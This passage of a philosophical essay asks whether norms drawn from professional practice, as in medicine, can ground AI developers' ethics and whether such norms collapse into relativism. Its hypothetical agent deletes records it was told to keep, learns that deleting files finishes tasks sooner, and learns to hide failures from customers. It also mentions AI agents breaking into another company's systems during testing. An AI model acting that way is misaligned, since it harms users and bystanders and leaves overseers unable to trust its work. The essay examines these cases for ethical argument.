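Ben-Moshe, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, wants to keep a morality internal to medicine while letting patients help make it. He worries that without such a morality, doctors become technicians who supply whatever patients or governments ask for. In his example, a mentally competent woman asks a surgeon to amputate her healthy left leg, which has always felt alien to her. A general moral theory might show that the operation is permissible, but many doctors would still think it falls outside a doctor's role.

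He argues that medicine, like chess, has an end that partly defines it, even though nobody discovered that end in nature. He describes it as "benefitting patients in need of prima facie medical treatment and care". He admits that this is vague, so he adds a procedure for working out the details. Doctors, patients, and other professionals such as lawyers and philosophers, who represent society, discuss what the end requires of doctors, and doctors' judgements can carry more weight. The resulting norms are correct if all the relevant people took part, had the necessary knowledge, kept the end in view and reached agreement without pressure.

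Patients take part because they know their own values and because, in his view, the relationship between doctor and patient is part of the craft. This is a good reply to Veatch, since it makes patients insiders. It also explains why the old paternalism was wrong by medicine's own standards, because doctors had made the rules without the patients whose participation would have made them valid.

Ben-Moshe and Veatch differ most clearly on executions. Veatch thinks that if a society is justified in executing criminals, it may give some doctors the task. Ben-Moshe answers that it should appoint somebody else, since killing a prisoner does not benefit a patient. France had done much the same by employing Sanson as an executioner.

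His account is less decisive about assisted death, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a lethal dose benefits a dying patient. The participants would have to discuss it and see what they agreed on. The same is true of the healthy leg, since the woman and her surgeon may disagree about whether she needs treatment.

An actual panel can also get things wrong, so Ben-Moshe (2019) argues in *Might there be a medical conscience?* that a doctor can refuse to provide a treatment if the appropriate people, deliberating under the right conditions, would not have accepted it. The objection is then a claim about medicine, not only about the doctor's private morality.

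This is the most promising of the internal accounts, but it supports only a limited version of premise 4. The procedure assumes that people should not force agreement and that they owe reasons to those affected, and Ben-Moshe acknowledges that his account depends on such assumptions. He also says the obligations he has in mind are professional ones in a broad sense, not distinctively moral commands. A doctor who asks why she should respect medicine's norms at all would still need an answer to Hart's objection.

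### What carries over to AI development

In his 2005 paper, Pellegrino extends his method to lawyers, teachers and ministers of religion, who all serve people lacking something essential, such as justice or knowledge, and ask for their trust. AI developers fit part of this description, because hardly anyone outside a leading company can tell whether its newest model is safe, and the public depends on what developers say. Arras traces professionals' duty to put others first to this kind of inequality in knowledge and power, and his reasoning applies to AI with little change.

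The promise is harder to transfer to AI development. A doctor makes it to a particular patient, who wants to get better. AI companies also make promises, such as those in their published safety policies, but they choose what to promise and can change it. And they make no promise to many of the people their systems affect. Hugging Face, for example, had not asked OpenAI for anything when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Mittelstadt's point that AI developers have no equivalent of the patient matters here because Pellegrino's whole derivation starts from a patient.

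AI developers are closer to a different figure in Pellegrino's chapter, the doctor as clinical scientist, whose ethic consists of objectivity, honest records and technical competence. Pellegrino thought this ethic inadequate for a healer because it treats the patient as an object of study. AI developers get nearly the same norms from good technical work, and those norms are inadequate for a similar reason.

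Miller and Brody's approach is more useful for developers because it does not require a single end. Their duties of competence and honesty apply to AI development almost unchanged. The duty to avoid disproportionate harm also applies, but a doctor usually weighs risks and benefits for the same patient, while a developer may weigh a benefit to users against a danger to someone else. Fidelity is the hardest to apply, because faithfulness to the customer is the wrong guide if, for example, the customer asks an AI agent to do something that would damage a competitor's computers.

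The lack of an agreed purpose may matter less than it seems. Veit (2025) notes that philosophers have made hardly any progress towards a consensus on how to define health and disease. Doctors still set broken legs, because everyone can recognise this as a clear case of what medicine is for. General-purpose AI has few such cases, but it does have clear failures. For example, nobody in the field defends a test that ends with a break-in at another company. Developers could therefore agree on some things they must not do before they agree on what their work is for. Their reason would be the harm to others, which people outside the field can see as well as developers can.

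Rhodes's argument depends on a bargain that AI developers have not made. Doctors accept special duties in return for powers that the law denies to everyone else, but developers built powerful systems without asking for permission. Sharma's licensing scheme would create such a bargain, and the public would help set its terms. The Hippocratic Oath also needed support from outsiders. Pellegrino writes that it began with a small group of Greek physicians who wanted to distinguish themselves from the many itinerant healers, and that it spread widely only after Judaism, Christianity and Islam adopted it. A minority of careful developers could likewise start with a strict code, but its wider success may depend on people outside the field.

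Ben-Moshe's procedure is the part most worth copying, though it works better for specialized systems than for general-purpose ones. For software that ranks emergency calls, a company could bring together dispatchers, paramedics and people who have had to call an ambulance, and they would probably agree on what the software should achieve. A general-purpose model affects so many people in so many ways that there is no obvious list of participants. Ben-Moshe's reasons for including patients also don't fully cover bystanders, who have no relationship with the developer and may know nothing useful about the system. Bystanders' claim to a say rests on the risk they bear, as Dobbe and his colleagues would argue. For example, someone who has never used a model can still die if it helps an attacker shut down the local hospital.

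## Do norms made this way collapse into relativism?

Suppose the dispatchers, paramedics and former callers decide that nobody should use the emergency-call software until the company understands every failure in testing. A similar group in another city prefers to launch early and fix faults as they appear. Critics of the argument from practice say that neither group could be wrong, because each has met the only standards that apply to it. MacIntyre faced much the same charge. A writer in The New York Review of Books noted that readers of *After Virtue* could easily take him to favour a form of cultural relativism, with norms valid only relative to local traditions.

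The charge of relativism is most serious for the ambitious reading of premise 4, which denies that developers need an outside theory of value even to justify their norms, because if nothing outside a practice can support its norms, it is hard to see how anything outside it could correct them.

### Two laboratories and a leaderboard

Suppose two laboratories have each built an AI agent to manage files and servers for businesses. The agents are equally capable, and in about one run in 1,000, each deletes records that the user told it to keep, and nobody knows why.

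Laboratory A holds its agent back until its researchers understand why it sometimes deletes records. They run 1,000 tests a day and see the failure about once a day. Laboratory B releases an agent with the same fault to 200 companies, warns them about the deletions and asks for reports. If each company uses the agent 50 times a day, B hears of about ten failures a day, so it collects as many in a week as A does in ten weeks. But B's customers lose records, and so do people who never dealt with B, such as the patients of a clinic that uses the agent.

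Laboratories A and B each meet their own standards. A's staff think a good engineer can explain what her system does before anyone depends on it, while B's staff think a good engineer learns from real use and does not put too much trust in laboratory tests. Both views are respectable. OpenAI found failures in its model for long-running tasks only after staff began using it, which supports B's view. The break-in at Hugging Face supports A's view, because OpenAI's staff had resumed testing before they understood the warning signs.

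In another imagined field, people define excellence only as gains on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The same agent tops the leaderboard there because the benchmark checks only whether it finished the task. Nobody in the field records the deletions or thinks anyone should.

### Three arguments for relativism

People who make the charge of relativism often run three arguments together, and a reply to one of them may leave the others standing. The two laboratories illustrate the argument from conflict:

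1. Two communities hold incompatible standards, and each meets its own.
2. Only the standards of some community can justify a norm.
3. Neither community has to accept the other's standards, and no standard stands above both.
4. So neither community's norms are better than the other's.

A's staff can complain that B's customers lose records, but B's staff already know this and consider it a reasonable price for learning faster.

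The benchmark field is a better illustration of the argument from collective error:

1. Good work in a practice is whatever meets the standards its members accept.
2. Members go wrong, as members, only when their work falls short of good work.
3. So members who all meet the standards they accept cannot all be wrong.

In *Honor Among Thieves*, Sanders (1993) describes a case that makes the conclusion hard to accept. He imagines professionals whose code requires them to obey their employer whatever the consequences for the public, and suggests that G. Gordon Liddy, who helped plan the Watergate burglary, may once have seen himself as one of them. Such people could have a real code and live up to it, even though outsiders might be horrified.

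Sanders also gives a reason to doubt the first premise. He distinguishes "social" standards of competence, which depend on other people's goals, from "Platonic" ones, which follow from the task. A ship's captain has to get the ship safely to its destination, whatever other captains think. If the task sets the standard, everyone in a profession could be bad at it. But the standard then depends largely on how people describe the task. As Sanders notes, a heart specialist may see the job as fixing hearts, and some of what that requires could endanger the rest of the patient. People in the benchmark field would say that their task is to raise scores, and by that standard they are doing it well.

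The argument from scope concerns who has to follow the norms:

1. The standards of a practice bind only people who take part in it.
2. People can build and sell dangerous AI systems without taking part in it.
3. So safety norms drawn from the practice do not bind everyone whose systems could do harm.

B's founder could say that her company makes products and never joined A's community of careful researchers. This argument could succeed even if every serious AI researcher held the same standards.

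None of these arguments follows from the mere fact that communities differ. The ethicist John Hospers warned that many people who call themselves relativists believe only that one principle applies differently in different places. *Fourth Counter-Argument* (2022), a blog essay critical of MacIntyre, quotes him as saying that one might as well speak of "gravitational relativism" because a stone falls and a balloon rises. If A sold its agent to hospitals and B sold its agent to hobbyists with good backups, both could be following the rule that nobody should suffer a loss they cannot recover from. The example therefore gives both laboratories the same agent, fault and kind of customer.

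Pluralists go further than Hospers, holding that there can be several good standards, none of them the best. Gothic and modernist architects value different things in a building, and a critic can admire both schools, though architects of either school would condemn a roof that fell in. A pluralist could likewise respect both laboratories and still say that the benchmark field has a poor idea of good work. A relativist could say that about any of the three only by the standards of some group.

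### How a tradition can fail by its own standards

MacIntyre's fullest answer is in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). According to Grant's *Thomist or Relativist?*, the book has to reconcile two claims. The first is that there are no neutral, timeless standards rich enough to settle moral disputes. Everybody has to respect formal rules such as the law of non-contradiction, but beyond these, people reason with the commitments of some tradition. The second is that one tradition can be rationally superior to another.

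MacIntyre reconciles them by looking at how traditions run into trouble. The members of any tradition recognise some problems in it, such as contradictions between its authorities or new experience that doesn't fit its teaching. They make progress when they solve these problems while keeping their basic commitments. If they repeatedly fail, they have what he calls an epistemological crisis. Some of them may then learn a rival tradition from the inside, until they can see their own tradition as the rival's members see it. They have good reason to adopt the rival if it can explain why their own tradition ran into the problem, can solve or avoid that problem, and is not in a crisis itself. No neutral judge is necessary, because the members recognise the failure by their old standards.

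MacIntyre took his model from physics. In the 1984 postscript to *After Virtue*, he argues that Newton's physics was superior to its rivals because it solved problems on which they had made no progress by their own standards. We can see this only if we know what the rivals were trying to do.

B could reach a crisis of this kind. Its staff believe that a released product should become more reliable as reports come in. Suppose they fix every deletion that customers report, but the failures keep returning in new forms. A's researchers then discover that the agent learned in training that deleting files lets it finish sooner, and that B's fixes only taught it to avoid the patterns customers had noticed. A could explain B's failure and show B how to deal with it. As long as A's own research was in good order, B's staff would have reason to adopt more of A's approach because of their own belief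 that products should improve.

The same could happen to A. Its researchers might understand every failure they found in testing and then see the agent fail in unfamiliar ways as soon as customers used it. B's staff could explain that customers do things testers never think of. So which laboratory is right depends partly on what happens to each of them, and a relativist cannot accept that.

Robert Wachbroit raised the main difficulty in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1983. He argued that when two traditions conflict, people can settle the dispute rationally only by appealing to principles independent of both. If they can do so, MacIntyre was wrong to say that moral reasoning always belongs to a tradition. If they can't, they have no good reason to prefer one tradition to another.

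MacIntyre replied in the postscript that these are not the only possibilities. People who recognise one another as rivals on an important question must already share something, and may give weight to some of the same considerations. A's and B's staff, for example, all care about finding failures. He admitted that nothing guarantees two traditions will have enough in common to settle their dispute. *Fourth Counter-Argument* treats admissions like this as proof that he is left with relativism or at least pluralism. That conclusion is too quick, because MacIntyre aims at his "best theory so far", which later inquiry could overturn, and scientists hold their theories on the same terms without becoming relativists.

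Other critics say that MacIntyre can identify a superior tradition only by the standards of his own. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that this objection is mistaken. In the laboratory case the critics seem wrong, because B's staff can see, without borrowing any of A's standards, that the failures keep returning. They might need A's standards to appreciate the cure, so the objection has some force there.

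MacIntyre holds that people may be justified by their tradition's standards in believing something false. Grant, writing about truth, finds this view natural and defends it against philosophers who define truth by justification. A whole field may be justified in thinking its agent safe, but if the agent is going to delete a patient's records, the field's agreement will not stop it. So a community can be wrong about its systems, however well it meets its standards. It is harder to show in this way that a community can also be wrong about what counts as excellent, because no event refutes a preference for high scores.

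The benchmark field is the hardest case for MacIntyre. Its members could face a crisis if they found that models had seen the answers in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, but they would respond by writing better benchmarks. The deleted records would not cause a crisis, because the field never claimed to prevent such deletions.

MacIntyre would probably deny that such a field is a practice at all. In the postscript he argues that a brilliant chess player who cares only about winning misses the internal goods of chess, since he could win at something else. A developer who cares only about topping the leaderboard is in the same position. But if the benchmark field is not a practice, its members can say that the standards of a practice don't apply to them. Denying that the field is a practice therefore avoids the argument from collective error but invites the argument from scope,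 which MacIntyre's account of traditions doesn't answer. Grant reports that MacIntyre considers people who belong to no tradition to be in moral and intellectual destitution, but that might not trouble B's founder.

So this reply answers the argument from conflict when rivals share some aims, and the argument from collective error when the facts can prove a community wrong. However, it requires patience. Trenery (2014), in a doctoral thesis that defends MacIntyre against the charge of relativism, derives from his work a retrospective measure that justifies a surviving tradition only provisionally. The physicists who disagreed with Newton lost an argument when they were proved wrong, but a laboratory with mistaken release norms may learn of its mistake from an accident, which may harm people who don't work there. MacIntyre also warns against confusing the winner of an argument with the group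 that ends up in power, and B could lose every argument to A and still take all of A's customers.

### Does human nature supply the missing standard?

MacIntyre later decided that practices and traditions needed more support than he had given them. In the prologue he added to *After Virtue* in 2007, he wrote that his attempt to explain the human good in purely social terms was "bound to be inadequate" without a metaphysical grounding. Bernacchio and Sinnicks work out what this change means for business ethics in *Practice, Reason, and the Good*.

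In his later books, especially *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre describes good human lives much as a biologist might describe the lives of wolves or dolphins. For each species, some things help its members flourish and others do not. Human beings flourish partly by reasoning about what to do, including whether the things they want are worth wanting. Bernacchio and Sinnicks argue that people develop this ability mainly in practices, because a practice gives them standards other than their own desires. A hockey player who badly wants to score, for example, learns to pass to a team-mate in a better position.

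This gives an outsider a way to criticise the benchmark field. If a developer there wonders whether a higher score is worth having, his colleagues have no standard that would help him think about it. The field discourages an ability that human beings need, which is a defect even if everyone in it is content. So the argument from collective error fails, because a practice can meet its accepted standards and still be defective.

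MacIntyre's naturalism also supports norms that apply to everyone. He believes that people can learn from one another only if they keep certain basic norms, which he calls the natural law. Bernacchio and Sinnicks conclude that practitioners have reason to listen to outsiders, including radical critics who think that nobody should take part in the practice. Their example is climate change, but the point also applies to the clinic's patients. B's founder could not refuse to hear them on the grounds that they know nothing about software, or that she never joined a profession.

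A general account of human flourishing is less useful for choosing between the laboratories. Patients flourish more if nobody deletes their records, which favours A, but they also benefit from tools that improve quickly, which may favour B. The account would not determine how many lost records a faster cure is worth.

MacIntyre's change of mind means giving up the ambitious reading of premise 4, because an account of human flourishing is an external theory of value. Bernacchio and Sinnicks openly accept that one is needed. They discuss the claim that traditional banking was a practice with its own internal goods. A critic might say that banks should abandon those goods for efficiency and economic growth. A defender can't answer this from within banking and has to show why the practice matters in human life more broadly.

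They think this strengthens MacIntyre's framework, and they may be right, since he never relied on practices alone. The modest reading also still holds, because the hockey player can learn to pass without an account of human nature. But anyone who hoped to avoid arguments about human nature, as Burbidge did, has to face them again, with all the disagreement Snell expected.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

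Another reply tries to rely on less theory. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never dock and start again. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell applies this image to ethics. He thinks that people acquire an ethical outlook by growing up in a community, until its reasons become "second nature" to them, and that they always have an obligation to examine and criticise its standards.

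Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, quotes a passage in which McDowell allows people to ask, without stepping outside ethics altogether, whether reasons really are as they seem from the outlook they were brought up in. *Between Tradition and Criticism* (2019), a blog post about an essay of the same name, reports that the philosopher Sabina Lovibond holds a similar view. She rejects the idea of criticism from "some fantasized external standpoint" and thinks that our upbringing leaves room for as much independence of mind as we actually have. Her view allows that people in some communities may have very little.

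This is a reply to the argument from collective error. Its first premise equates good work with whatever meets the accepted standards, but one standard that engineers accept is that they should look for mistakes in the others. B's staff, for instance, believe that anyone who tests a product should know that she is testing it. The clinic's patients are in effect testing the agent, and they don't know. Once somebody points this out, B's staff can see by their own standards that they were all wrong, and they have a reason to stop selling to clinics, or at least to insist that clinics tell their patients.

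The benchmark field has much less to work with. If its members had no standard except the score, they could criticise a badly designed benchmark but nothing else. Real developers have other standards, because they also have children, see doctors and lose files. A researcher whose own medical records disappeared might well ask what the leaderboard left out, but she would be relying on something she knew as a patient. The field may not be able to repair its norms using the practice alone. It probably can if its members draw on everything they believe, but then their norms no longer depend on the practice alone, so the ambitious reading of premise 4 fails again.

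Revising a norm from within does not always improve it. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers revised their own standard for acceptable O-ring damage flight by flight, and each revision made the next one easier. Neurath's sailors, who rebuild their ship at sea, can tell that a repair has failed if water comes in. Anyone who calls a revised norm an improvement needs a similar test.

Zovko and Renić (2024) point out in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock, never on the open sea. This is a reasonable warning to developers that some repairs can't be made at full speed. A company may have to stop training a model while it works out what went wrong, as OpenAI did in September 2026. But the objection doesn't prove that people have a neutral place from which to judge all their beliefs at once, which is what the dock stands for in Neurath's image,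 and a company doesn't need such a place to stop work.

Revising norms from within does little to resolve conflict between groups, since two groups could each revise their norms for years and end up with very different ones that both work. Schuringa argues that practical wisdom, the ability to judge well that unites virtues such as courage and justice, stays the same while ethical outlooks vary. His main evidence is an extreme case from the philosopher Jonathan Lear, in which an ethical outlook collapses but practical wisdom survives. If Schuringa is right, wise people at A and B share an ability, and neither group is trapped in its own outlook. They could still disagree about when to release the agent, and none of this would affect a founder who had joined neither group.

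### Jaeggi on the problems a practice exists to solve

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi suggests a test for telling improvement from mere change. In *Critique of Forms of Life* (published in German in 2014), she describes forms of life, such as the family or the modern city, as bundles of social practices through which people try to solve problems. A form of life goes wrong when it cannot solve the problems it faces, including those it creates.

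Jaeggi calls her method immanent critique and distinguishes it from internal criticism, which only holds people to their stated commitments. An internal critic tells a company that it has broken its own published policy, and the company can fix this by following the policy. An immanent critic looks for a conflict within the norms themselves, one that would cause problems even if people followed them perfectly. The remedy may be to change the norms. Jaeggi judges the result by whether people are learning from their problems or have found ways to avoid learning, rather than by a fixed idea of the good life.

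Jaeggi's test works well on both laboratories. B releases early to find failures that testing would miss. If its staff are so busy with the next release that nobody reads the reports, B has blocked the learning that was supposed to justify its customers' losses. A holds its agent back to understand it. If A keeps testing the same few situations, waiting no longer adds to anyone's understanding. Either laboratory could do better on Jaeggi's test, depending on what its staff do with what they find, and anyone with access to the records could apply it.

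It also works for the benchmark field, where MacIntyre's account of traditions was of little use. People invented benchmarks to find out which systems could do useful work. If scores keep rising while the agents remain just as likely to destroy a clinic's records, the field is failing at the problem it was created to solve. Everyone in it may be satisfied, but the argument from collective error fails, because a group can be mistaken about whether it is solving its problem.

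On Jaeggi's view, somebody has to say what the problem is. People in the benchmark field might answer that their founders' reasons no longer matter and that today's problem is to beat a rival company. Jaeggi accepts that people interpret problems in the light of their norms, but she can reply that some interpretations ignore recurring difficulties. In this case, however, the difficulties recur at the clinic, and the field will notice them only if its members already think that harm to the clinic is their concern.

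The same weakness shows up with the system that picks dissidents out of a crowd. Its builders may be excellent at learning from their problems. Jaeggi could say that a government that silences dissidents is refusing to learn from its own citizens. That is true and important, but it seems an odd account of what is wrong with helping to arrest dissidents, who would complain mainly about prison and only secondarily about the government's failure to learn.

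Immanent critique only partly resolves the question of scope, for the same reason. An outsider can judge whether a laboratory is solving its problems, so criticism is not limited to members. But B's founder could agree that her company was bad at learning and still ask why she owed it to anyone to do better.

### Common morality as an outer limit

Common morality, with its rules against deception and needless harm, applies to an AI founder whether or not she thinks of herself as an engineer, so she has a duty to the people her product may hurt. Beauchamp used common morality to test what doctors had agreed among themselves, and the same test can be applied to the norms AI developers agree on.

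This is the simplest and best reply to the argument from scope. The founder never joined a profession, but she didn't have to join anything to have a duty not to deceive people. The reply also answers the most extreme cases of collective error, because Liddy's imagined colleagues and Hart's poisoner can meet every standard of their trade and still act wrongly.

Common morality gives less guidance in ordinary cases. B does not deceive its customers, since it warned them about the deletions. But it may have wronged the clinic's patients, who received no warning and might be harmed if a doctor could not see their drug allergies. So the rules would probably require B to keep its agent out of clinics, or to make sure that a clinic could restore any record before a patient needed it. Once B has done this, the rules don't obviously favor A over B, and some of their remaining disagreement may be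 harmless pluralism. This concedes only that more than one way of working is acceptable, though a relativist might see it as an admission of defeat.

Common morality supports only limited criticism of the benchmark field. It forbids the field's members to expose people to agents that could seriously harm them, but it doesn't rule out a foolish idea of excellence as long as the agents stay on test machines. MacIntyre and Jaeggi explain more of what is wrong with such a field.

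A limit of this kind also has to deal with risk, and the rules people learn as children are not much help in judging a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. Everyone agrees that a company should not poison its neighbours, but that rule does not settle how much risk to them is acceptable. Developers have relevant knowledge, such as how little 300 clean tests prove. Applying a rule against needless harm to an AI agent therefore requires good technical work, but that work depends on the rule for its moral point, which is a problem for premise 4.

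A relativist may ask whose morality is common. Moral codes have differed widely over who counts morally, as the history of slavery shows, and Pellegrino objected that common morality was a social construction. But resolving the laboratories' dispute requires only a few very general rules, which A, B and the clinic already accept. If a company's leaders really saw nothing wrong with deceiving people or letting them die, their disagreement with everyone else would be about much more than AI. Their customers would be unlikely to find their position reasonable just because it was sincere.

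### The counter-charge against external theories

Defenders of the argument from practice can answer the charge of relativism by pointing out that moral theorists, like groups that start from their own standards, rely on premises that other people reject. MacIntyre makes this case in *After Virtue*. He describes one person who has saved for a small house and resents rising taxes, and another who is struck by how arbitrary the distribution of wealth is. Nozick supplies a theory for the first, based on what people are entitled to keep. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), supplies one for the second, based on the principles people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would occupy. MacIntyre grants that each conclusion follows from its premises, but he denies that anyone has a way to weigh entitlement against need that both sides would have to accept.

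The same thing happens with the laboratories. A follower of Rawls might ask which release policy someone would choose if she could turn out to be either B's founder or one of the clinic's patients, and would probably favour A. A follower of Nozick would ask whether B had violated anyone's rights, and might excuse the losses of customers who had agreed to the risk. A utilitarian would ask whether B's faster learning prevented more harm than it caused. Someone who consults all three has three contested starting points instead of one. MacIntyre quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who concluded that once the well-developed theories have been set out, "philosophy is a matter of opinion".

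This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that a moral theory will end the argument, but it is a weaker defence of practice-based norms. Flaws in moral theories do not show that those norms are sound. Contested premises are also different from relativism. The followers of Rawls and Nozick contradict each other, and each side thinks the other is mistaken about justice, whereas a relativist about the two laboratories thinks there is nothing for them to be mistaken about. Grant's separation of truth from justification explains the difference, because people who disagree about which view is justified can still agree that one of the views may be true.

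A defender of practice-based norms could also say that A's standards are correct even though some people dispute them. MacIntyre says something like this about his own tradition. But the defender can then no longer hold that A's standards are correct because A's engineers accept them, and has to explain what else makes them correct. The best explanations appeal to human flourishing or to rules that bind everyone, and both come from outside the practice.

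External theories also have an advantage that does not depend on anyone accepting them. A utilitarian has to count the clinic's patients, and Rawls asks everyone to consider that they might be one of them. Someone who rejects either theory can still see that the patients' losses are relevant. A community that judges itself only by its own standards may leave the patients out, and they would then have nothing in those standards to appeal to.
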